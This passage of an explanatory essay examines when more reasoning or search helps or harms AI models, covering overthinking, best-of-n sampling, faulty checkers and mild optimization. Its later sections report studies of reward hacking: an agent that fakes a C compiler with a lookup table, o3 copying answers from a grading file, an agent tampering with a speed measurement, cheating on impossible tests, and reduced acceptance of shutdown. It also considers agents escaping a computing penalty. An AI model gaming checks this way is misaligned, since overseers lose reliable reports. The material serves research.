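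Two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations when they were given only the total time at the start, and in 32 per cent when each message also included the time left. When the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time, they reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent. So the model could negotiate well under a limit, but did badly when it had to keep track of time itself.

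Reminders of the deadline mainly made the agents more willing to accept an offer. For an offer of the same value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the reminders. The reminders did not make the agents think harder. They wrote about 65 reasoning tokens per message without the reminders and 67 with them, and their first offers were worth almost the same.

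A countdown adds pressure, but it also gives the agents useful information about how much time is left. To separate the two, Sehgal and colleagues replaced it with a repeated message that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. The agents made even more deals with this message than with the countdown, so in this case a reminder of the pressure helped, which is the opposite of choking. Across ten model configurations, the countdown clearly increased the number of deals in five and didn't reduce it in any.

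One result looks more like a lost skill. In a version where messages no longer used up simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini normally reached a deal in at least 95 per cent of negotiations. When the researchers told it to work out before each move how much time had passed, it reached a deal in only 21 per cent of four-minute negotiations and 60 per cent of six-minute ones. This resembles what happens when a person's attention shifts away from a task. But the stakes had not changed, and the calculations may have used up the time, since the model did better in the longer negotiations. GPT-5.1 did much better with the same kind of instruction.

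Some models also failed to hurry. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each message, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens at a time and ran out of time after a few messages. It reached a deal in 3 per cent of negotiations when it could see the countdown and in none when it could not. With its reasoning turned off, it reached a deal in about 31 per cent. A nervous person might instead rush and make mistakes.

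### Testing for choking in the strict sense

None of these studies shows a model choking in the strict sense. Claude's cheating, the harmful tools and the harmful memes are all changes of method. GPT-5-mini lost a skill, but not because the stakes had risen. But the studies can't rule out choking, because none of them raised the stakes on a task that a model could already do while leaving it no other way to succeed.

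Researchers could adapt the fair test of stated stakes proposed earlier, using problems that a model usually solves and that offer no shortcut. A control prompt would contain an equally long but unimportant passage, since any extra text can distract a model. If accuracy fell only when the stakes were high, the stakes would be causing the model to perform below its normal skill.

Steering could then test for something like over-arousal. The experimenters would strengthen the "desperate" or "afraid" vector on the same problems without mentioning any stakes. They would compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will damage a model's output. If accuracy rose with a little steering and fell with more, and if high stakes activated the same vector, the model would have its own version of the Yerkes–Dodson curve. Unlike the researchers in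 India, the experimenters could measure the internal activity directly instead of inferring it from the size of the reward.

<!-- Note to editor: S3 (the full Sofroniew et al. paper) is not used, because the refusal recorded for its arXiv copy said the work was not to be used or sought elsewhere. The arousal correlation requested in the brief (r = 0.66) appears only in that paper, so it is left out. The account of the study relies on Anthropic's own summary (S2). -->

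## When does more thinking make answers worse?

Thinking more can make people perform worse, even when nothing is at stake. On some tasks, people who put their thoughts into words do worse than people who simply answer. If reasoning also hurts language models on these tasks, experiments on people could help predict when extra reasoning will make a model's answers worse.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They adapted six such tasks for language models and compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning. In most cases, they got this reasoning by prompting an ordinary language model to think step by step. They also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but couldn't turn its reasoning off, so they compared it with GPT-4o answering directly.

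### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

On three of the tasks, written reasoning hurt models too:

- Hidden grammars: the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow unstated rules and decides whether a new string follows them. People can often do this without being able to say how. Reasoning cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5 to 64.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On a smaller set of problems, o1-preview got 57.7 per cent right and GPT-4o, answering directly, got 94.0.
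- Faces: the model sees a face and looks for the same person among five pictures that all fit the same verbal description. All six models did worse with reasoning, although the drop for one of them could be chance.
- Rules with exceptions: the model learns labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback. One feature gives the right label for eight of the ten, but only the licence plate works for all of them. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten. A prompt that told it to match licence plates removed the harm.

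The other three tasks gave mixed results:

- Contradictions: people who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at spotting the contradiction. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent on one set of statements, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2 to 68.2.
- Tilting cups: people judge when water will reach a cup's rim better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning made no clear difference to any of the five models.
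- Choosing a flat: people who briefly saw 48 facts about four flats chose worse after deliberating than after a distracting task. Reasoning helped most models. On the easiest choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81 to 95 per cent.

Liu and colleagues explain the split by whether models share the limit that causes the human failure. Words describe faces and irregular patterns poorly, whether a person or a model writes them. But models have read a lot of formal logic, which the people in the contradiction study had not studied, and they can reread every fact about a flat. They also have no experience of handling cups that verbal reasoning could interfere with.

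The human findings were a good guide to where reasoning makes answers worse. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of reasoning and direct answers, and none showed as large an average loss as their six tasks. But six tasks are too few to establish the explanation. Adapting the tasks may also have removed what made some of them hard for people, who saw each fact about the flats for only four seconds.

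### Do the explanations hold up?

Later work supports the idea that models can use patterns they can't describe. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on games with hidden rules. Most models learned the ordinary rules well, but reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning ones on the special rules, much as GPT-4o did with the vehicles. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), models often stated a faulty rule and still gave the right answer. On one dataset, this happened 7.5 times as often as the reverse, where a correctly stated rule made up for a failure to pick up the pattern directly.

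Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used the human theory to make a new prediction. If stereotyped associations come from the same kind of statistical learning as hidden grammars, reasoning should weaken them. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (completely stereotyped), reasoning lowered the average score from 0.41 to 0.13 in OpenAI's models and from 0.59 to 0.18 in Anthropic's. Google's and Meta's models showed no clear change.

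The theory also predicts weaker associations for words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral even though it usually appears near bad things. Apsel and Jones found no such reduction. Safety training may have taught some models to avoid stereotypes when they reason. If so, the human theory's prediction was correct, but for the wrong reason.

More thinking also seems to worsen reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the evidence is weaker. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 a test with questions about what one character thinks another character thinks. It got 83.8 per cent right at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. The setting made little difference on two easier tests.

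Some of that drop may have occurred because models reached a length limit before they finished answering. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the same length. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning early and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1 to as much as 70.6 per cent. That could have happened either because the extra reasoning was harmful or because the model had been reaching the limit.

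### Following the wrong clue for longer

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). In some runs, they controlled reasoning length by giving the model a budget or changing its effort setting. In others, they set no length, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by reasoning length.

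| Task | What went wrong in longer reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects in a prompt that also contains irrelevant maths or code | The model returned to the irrelevant material | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with maths and about 80% with code |
| Simple questions worded like famous paradoxes | The model tried to solve the famous paradox | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate |
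| Predicting students' grades | The model gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress | Claude Opus 4's errors grew |
| Logic puzzles with many clues | The model tried every possibility and doubted sound deductions | Longer answers were less accurate when models chose their own length |

The counting questions were trivial. One stated that the model had an apple and an orange, added a sentence about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. When the questions included five distracting sentences, DeepSeek-R1 got about 70 per cent of its shortest answers right and about 30 per cent of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less with answer length, and on the version with code it was more accurate at a higher effort setting.

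The budget experiments are better evidence that length makes answers worse. Sorting answers by length can't show this, because a model may write more after it has already gone wrong. On the logic puzzles, the decline was clear only when models chose their own length, and some models improved with a larger budget.

The failures were also often avoidable. Showing models a few examples of other students and their grades largely stopped them from relying on the wrong features. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning got longer. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), the effect of longer answers also depended on the prompt. They were less accurate on every benchmark when misleading material was added. Without it, they were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others.

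Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 said yes less often, falling from 60 to 47 per cent of answers, while o3 said yes slightly more often. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend.

### Overthinking usually wastes tokens

Researchers use "overthinking" both for reasoning that makes an answer worse and for reasoning that merely uses more computation than it needs. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for overthinking on easy questions and for underthinking, or reasoning too little, on hard ones. Several models had a switch for reasoning, so the same model can be compared with and without it.

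| Model | Easy, reasoning off | Easy, reasoning on | Hard, reasoning off | Hard, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

Reasoning improved accuracy even on the easy questions. The models still scored poorly on overthinking because the benchmark counts a correct answer only if it stays within a token limit, and averages the results over limits up to 1,000. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B used about 1,600 tokens on an easy question, so its score fell from 95.8 to 16.3 even though it got more answers right.

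The large gains on hard questions are partly due to how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only reasoning tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 percentage points. Their results show how much reasoning can help on problems suited to it, but not how common those problems are.

### What the highest effort settings buy

People using a model with an effort setting usually have to decide whether the next level up is worth the extra money. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared effort levels on tests of science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The token increases below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and efficiency scores.

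| Model and test | Change of setting | Increase in tokens | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, PhD-level science | high to extra high | 1.7 times | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, competition maths | medium to extra high | 2.3 times | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, broad knowledge | medium to extra high | 5.9 times | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | medium to extra high | 3.3 times | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, PhD-level science | high to maximum | 2.7 times | −1.7 |
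| DeepSeek V4 Pro, expert questions | high to maximum | 1.6 times | +2.4 |

Accuracy fell slightly in two of these cases. The 1.7-point drop on the science test is about three of its 198 questions. There is stronger evidence that gains became small near the top. Wani and colleagues also found that reasoning helped most on tasks where each step constrains the next, such as competition maths. It helped less on questions that mainly test recall, because a model can't recover a missing fact by thinking about it.

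AI agents show a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 89 tasks in a computer terminal. It solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. This is weak evidence of harm, since if a fair coin decided each of those 13 changes, the split would be at least this uneven more than half the time. They also ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The extra cost is much clearer, since on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the top setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

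Agents may still benefit from more search even when the top setting adds little. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave agents budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, far above the usual limits. Performance kept improving on cybersecurity, research-level mathematics and terminal tasks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. In the main experiments, each call to the model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens. Agents could use the rest of the budget to run tools, see the results and submit new answers.

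In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each submission was right and ended the attempt at the first success. More search can't lower the score under those rules. The Nairobi students had no such help, so their results and these curves measure different things.

### Why the extra steps fail

The Nairobi students gained little mainly because they lacked the right method or held a firm wrong intuition. A model may know the method and still make mistakes in applying it, and a longer task gives it more chances to do so. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model must rearrange items in a series of exact moves. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34 per cent of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10 per cent of those that needed more than 50.

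Suppose the chance of an error is 2 per cent at the start and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. In their model, the chance of making m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2)

This gives a 77 per cent chance of success for 10 steps, 34 per cent for 30 and 10 per cent for 50, close to what GPT-4o achieved. With a constant error rate of 2 per cent, the chance of success at 50 steps would be about 36 per cent.

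Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to extended reasoning, but the puzzles with more moves were also harder. The results show that errors build up when a task needs many exact steps, but not that a model would do better by writing less about the same puzzle. The error model also applies only where every step must be right, and one slip may not matter in an essay or a rough estimate.

Longer reasoning can also repair mistakes. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On a test that mainly rewards recognising patterns, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher. Whether more reasoning helps therefore depends partly on whether it corrects more errors than it introduces. This could explain the pattern Hu and colleagues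 describe in their survey, where accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls.

When a model checks its own reasoning, it often finds nothing. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that, in most cases, fewer than 30 per cent of these checks caught an earlier error. Some of the checks may have had no error to find, but they still used tokens. In agents, thinking can also replace a more useful action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that concluded it couldn't reach an online document and gave up without trying to open it.

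### More samples, tests and tools

A person who thinks for another minute usually continues the same line of thought. A machine can instead use extra effort to sample separate attempts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating the two as the same, because a longer chain of reasoning and a larger set of samples fail in different ways. A lack of improvement when one person working alone thinks for longer is therefore a poor guide to how much a machine can gain from sampling.

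Suppose a model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, and a program can recognise a right answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer to 89 per cent and 20 raise it to 99, even if longer reasoning would not improve any single attempt. Without a checker to identify the correct answer, the user might take a vote, which works if the right answer is the most common one. But copies of one model can share a misconception, as students in a class can, and if half the attempts make the same mistake, a larger vote makes that mistake more likely to win.

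Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the value of a checker on 100 programming problems. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs per problem, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one of the three.

| Method | Right answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, with the same model choosing | 376 |
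| The same, but keeping the first available program if the model fails to choose | 437 |
| Three attempts, with example tests choosing | 453 |

The last three rows use the same programs and differ only in how one was chosen. Choosing by results on the public example tests supplied with each problem worked best, and correctness was measured with separate hidden tests. Letting the model choose was worse than making a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. In mathematics, where there were no example tests, voting and the model's own choice did about equally well.

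With a checker, the user can also stop paying for more effort once an answer passes. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort setting and moved to the highest only if an external check failed. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6 per cent of the time with this method and 83.0 per cent when it always used its highest setting, and the method cost 17 per cent less. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. When models chose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than if they had chosen at random.

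Tools can remove the source of the errors. On the rearrangement puzzles, models that could use tools got 76 to 94 per cent right, while models limited to written reasoning got 17 to 42 per cent. Telling models to reason for longer added less than one percentage point.

People also do better with calculators, tests and second opinions. The Nairobi experiment gave students more time and more reason to use it, but none of these aids. The closest AI equivalent is a single model reasoning for longer without tools, which is also where the evidence that more thinking makes answers worse is strongest.

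### When nobody can check the answer

The advantage of extra samples shrinks if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it always passes right answers but also passes a share f of wrong ones. If the user takes the first answer that passes, and p is the chance that an attempt is right, the chance that the chosen answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a checker passes every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, an answer that passes has an 83 per cent chance of being correct when the model solves the problem one time in five, but only a 17 per cent chance when it solves the problem one time in a hundred. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change either percentage. Harder problems therefore need better checkers, and a long search with a poor checker may mostly find answers that pass only because of its faults.

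Many important answers cannot be checked quickly. There is no test for whether a policy is wise before someone tries it, as there is for whether a program runs correctly. A forecast can only be scored after the event. *FutureSim* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's forecasts of world events improved up to the high effort setting but no further at extra high.

Agents also can't always discard a failed attempt. In tasks that involved operating apps, the models' actions changed the apps, so Yang and colleagues let models compare several plans but carry out only one. This raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five models on these tasks, only slightly, from 48.7 to about 51 per cent. When it instead reviewed its own work every two steps, its success rate fell to 34.4 per cent.

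An emergency agency planning an evacuation could check some things before acting, such as whether the roads can carry the traffic, and a model could use that check to search through thousands of routes. The agency can't check in advance whether the storm will turn. If it asks the model that question a hundred times and the answers disagree, it learns that the model's answer is unstable, but if they agree, they may all contain the same mistake.

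## Does costly search keep AI systems away from extreme solutions?

A long search with a faulty checker can end with an answer that passes only because of the checker's mistakes. According to the objection from costly search, a sensible agent should rarely search that long, because each further step takes effort and tends to gain less than the one before.

### Where a costly search stops

The forum post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* builds on this objection by proposing to give an agent a goal that includes a penalty for thinking. Its author notes that animals are in a similar position, because thinking uses up their resources too.

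The post illustrates the idea with a slot machine that prints tickets, each with a random number from 0 to 1. The player pays for every ticket and can cash in only the highest one. If tickets were free, the player should keep drawing until one showed exactly 1. If they cost something, the player should stop at a high enough number, even though the goal is still to make as much money as possible.

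Suppose the top prize is 1, a ticket costs c, and the player's best number so far is m. Another ticket adds (1 − m)²/2 to the prize on average, so the player should stop once m reaches

1 − √(2c)

When a ticket costs 0.01, the player stops at 0.86, after about seven tickets on average. When a ticket costs a hundredth of that, the player stops at 0.986, after about 71. Making the prize 100 times larger has the same effect as this price cut.

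Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply the same rule to language models. Each ticket is an answer, and its number is the answer's score from a reward model, which rates answers. Their method matched the quality achieved with a fixed number of samples while generating 15 to 35 per cent fewer samples.

Some scores have no maximum, unlike the tickets. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the stopping threshold is μ × ln(μ/c). Cutting the search cost c by a factor of 100 raises the threshold by 4.6 times the average score, however high it already is. The critics are right that a costly search stops, but the stopping point depends on the stakes and the search cost, not on what kind of plan earned the score.

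An agent might also evade a penalty for thinking by moving its computing to a machine where nobody counts it. The post's author argues that the penalty could partly guard against this, because the agent will probably take the first acceptable action it finds, and most acceptable actions aren't escapes. But an agent that does escape can then search without penalty. With a 1 per cent chance of escape at each step, an agent would have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within 100 steps. The author finds the general direction promising but doesn't expect a straightforward version to work.

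Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a wiki page on agents that don't try too hard, points out that a capable agent trying to save effort might even build a second agent that maximises, because that takes less work than doing the job itself. An agent can also stop searching early overall while one of its steps still maximises. In *edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky suggests that if the part of the cauldron agent that proposes plans tries to use as little disk space as possible, it might propose flooding the room because that plan is shorter to store.

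### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, in which a scoring program picks one of n answers, makes it possible to calculate how far more search moves a system from its ordinary behaviour. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that a given answer outscores. Choosing the best of n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. The average logarithm of this factor, taken over the chosen answers, is the divergence from ordinary behaviour. If there are no ties, it equals

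log n − (n − 1)/n

In the earlier example with a flat price per token, a hundredfold rise in stakes justified 21.5 times as much reasoning. If a buyer scaled up sampling by the same factor, from 16 samples to 344, the divergence would rise from about 1.8 to 4.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A typical chosen answer would then be about 127 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, up from about six times.

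Two features of best-of-n favour the objection. The divergence grows slowly with n, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. The method also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one answer in a million exploits a fault in the scoring, the best of 344 samples will do so at most 344 times in a million.

Exploits may be more common than that. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the scoring is otherwise perfect. Define an honest answer's true quality as the share of honest answers it beats, and an exploit's as 0.

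| Samples | Divergence (nats) | Chance that an exploit wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 344 | 4.8 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 |

The winning score rises throughout the table, but true quality peaks at about 31 samples, roughly the square root of 1,000. If exploits were one in a million, quality would peak at about 1,000 samples. The best stopping point therefore depends mainly on how common exploits are, but a buyer who trusts the score decides when to stop based on price and stakes, and would stop at the best point only by luck. Higher stakes also lead the buyer to go further past the peak, even though a bad answer does more damage when the stakes are high.

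A buyer who responded to higher stakes as weakly as people do would be less likely to choose an exploit. If the buyer's sampling rose only as much as thinking time did in Nairobi, 16 samples would become 22, and the chance of choosing an exploit would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. A buyer who follows the cost-benefit rule more closely would take more samples, which would raise that chance further.

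Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in a 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised answers against an imitation, the answers' scores from the original model first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning.

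Later theoretical work reaches the same conclusion about sampling. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that as the number of samples, n, increases, best-of-n is more likely to choose answers on which the estimated and true rewards disagree. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) warns that a larger n can lower quality when the reward model is inaccurate. Both papers prove bounds, which don't show where quality will peak for a particular system.

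Developers can also change how common exploits are. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) examines training a model for best-of-n use, where only the best of n attempts counts. With n = 16, an answer that beats 99 per cent of the others gets a weight of about 14 in training, while a middling answer gets 0.0005. This trains the model to produce rare, very high-scoring answers, even if most of its attempts fail. If some of those answers are exploits, those exploits will become more common, and true quality will peak at fewer samples.

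### The compiler that won its search

Search over real programs can discard a genuine solution in favour of a fake one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required.

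In one task, an agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. During the search, it produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It also ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Looking up outputs in this table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

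More search didn't reliably close the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests, and in the worst cases the gap often grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common failure was a program whose parts worked separately but not together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Long search against a flawed test usually produced disappointing software, and only occasionally something as strange as the table.

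### When the shortcut is cheaper

The fake compiler was also less than half as long as the real one. Stopping early gives little protection when a shortcut that games a test takes less work than a genuine solution.

In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, noticed one that the grading program used, and copied the answers from it in two calls. A limit of five calls would have ruled out the honest method and left the shortcut available.

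A model can write a long chain of reasoning even when it has taken a shortcut to the answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems whose answers appeared in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers, and the models learned to copy them. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, these models could often give the rewarded answer almost immediately, while models that had not learned to copy needed most of their reasoning. Both kinds of model wrote reasoning of similar length, so counting tokens would not have distinguished them.

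An agent can reach an extreme score without the highest effort setting. *InferenceBench* (2026) tested agents on making a language model run faster. GPT-5.3 Codex, at medium effort, submitted a system that reported 118 million tokens a second because the agent had interfered with the measurement. The system still passed a separate quality check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6.

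Drexler's remedy of penalising computation can therefore backfire. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 in training, and each thousand tokens used reduces the reward by 0.1. An honest solution of 6,000 tokens earns 0.4, but a shortcut of 1,000 tokens that fools the checker earns 0.9. Without the penalty, both would earn 1. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* anticipates part of this problem. A general penalty on computing affects which plan an agent prefers as well as how long it searches, and it favours plans that are simple and quick to carry out. Such plans are often harmless, but copying the answer key is also simple and quick.

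### Does a bigger budget lead to more gaming?

Experiments have found that lowering effort can make models game tests either less or more. We would expect less gaming if longer search were the main danger, but there might be more if the main danger were easy shortcuts.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight tasks where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and the grading program checked only the format of the summaries.

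All six models with adjustable effort gamed the tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, though for three of them the difference was too small to be certain. Every model also had at least one task on which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort. A little reasoning may let a model reconsider a bad first idea, while more reasoning may help it find a better exploit.

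*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found a similar effect from extra attempts. It altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent, and the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. Repeated failure may partly explain the extra cheating, since *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that weakening a model's internal "desperation" activity cut its cheating from 97 to 64 per cent.

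In that experiment, letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human reduced cheating more than a smaller budget did. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that four newer Claude models still cheated on this benchmark at rates of 28 to 30 per cent, and at higher rates when they could use notes from earlier tasks.

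By contrast, all 13 models Thaman tested used shortcuts more often on harder tasks. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harder tasks had more data and tighter limits on time and memory, and the median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The available shortcuts stayed the same. Because Thaman changed several things at once, the tighter limits may not have caused the rise in shortcut use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found more gaming as tasks became harder, across most of the models and games it tested.

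A cheaper model can search more on the same budget. *SeVerus* (2026) gave the models Sol and Luna $5 for each attempt at proving that a program was correct. On 44 tasks where Sol ran out of money, the much cheaper Luna worked for a median of 79 minutes, spent $0.73 and solved 16. In 24 per cent of its attempts, Luna also tried shortcuts that the main proof checker would have accepted, compared with 13 per cent for Sol. They are different models, so the extra search may not explain the extra shortcuts. A second checker caught nearly all of these shortcuts, and the agents usually replaced them with real proofs.

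The clearest evidence for the objection comes from *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), in which agents tried to improve methods for training AI. Only 8 per cent of submissions changed the learning algorithm itself at the lowest effort level, compared with 64 per cent at the highest. Agents at low effort mostly adjusted settings, so less effort did keep them close to ordinary plans. But changing the algorithm produced the largest improvements, so low effort also kept them away from the best honest solutions.

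Strict limits have a similar drawback. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had two open models repair faulty programs. An enforced token limit cut the success rate by 20 percentage points, while the number of tokens per successful repair fell to about a twelfth. Telling the agents about the limit didn't help them work within it. The researchers did not measure gaming, but their result casts doubt on the idea that agents will economise sensibly once they know that computing is scarce.

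A better experiment would give one agent the same task under several enforced budgets. The task would have an honest solution and a shortcut, and the researchers would know how much effort each requires. If low-effort shortcuts are the main danger, gaming should be most common when the budget covers the shortcut but not the honest solution. If long search is the main danger, gaming should keep rising as the budget grows.

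### Training has already done some of the searching

A trained model can use a shortcut it found during training without searching for it again. In the DeepSeek maths training described earlier, the model wrote about 9.2 million answers. If a shortcut worked on every question and the model took it once in a million attempts, it would have come up about nine times. GRPO would have strongly reinforced an answer that used the shortcut if it was the only success in its group. After enough repetition, the model could use the shortcut immediately, and the user would pay for only a few tokens.

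Models game tests more after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after such training, and the trained versions gamed the eight tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often. The average increase across the pairs was much larger on coding tasks than on the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-V3 used shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. Both were built from the same original model, but their later training differed in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning.

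*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling as ways to find loopholes in regulations. On rules based on historical cases, reinforcement learning found 61 per cent of the loopholes and best-of-n found 54 per cent. On fictional rules, best-of-n did better, with 61 per cent against 52. Training on the historical rules also helped models find loopholes in rules they had never seen, without further training. On both of the other sets of rules, the best of these models beat models trained on the set itself by more than 15 percentage points.

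A limit on the deployed model's search can't undo this. Closing loopholes can help at either stage. Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, which cut shortcut use from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without clearly reducing task success. Such measures work only against loopholes that the designers know about or happen to block.

### Stopping because a result is good enough

An agent can stop searching because looking further isn't worth the time or effort, which philosophers call instrumental satisficing, or because it is satisfied with what it has, which they call genuine satisficing. *We Are Optimizers* separates the two with the example of a man selling his house. He has five offers, each 20 per cent higher than the one before. All the buyers are committed, he knows every offer in advance, and he loses nothing by waiting. Someone who settles for less only to save time or effort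 should take the highest offer, which is about twice the lowest. A genuine satisficer could take the third because it is enough.

Human experiments rarely show whether people stop searching because of the cost or because they think they have searched enough. A student in Basel who stopped after seven free cards may have been bored, or may have felt that seven was enough. The difference matters more for AI because its search costs are falling so fast. A system that stops because of cost will search further each year, unlike one that stops at a fixed standard.

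A fixed standard still doesn't guarantee an ordinary solution, because an extreme plan can meet it as well as a modest one can, as in the cauldron example.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a quantilizer, which limits how strongly an agent can favour any plan. For example, it might rank the plans that the agent would ordinarily produce and choose one at random from the top 1 per cent. No plan can then become more than 100 times as likely as before, whatever the stakes or the price of computing. This limit also applies to excellent honest plans, so the agent may fall short on problems where good solutions are rare.

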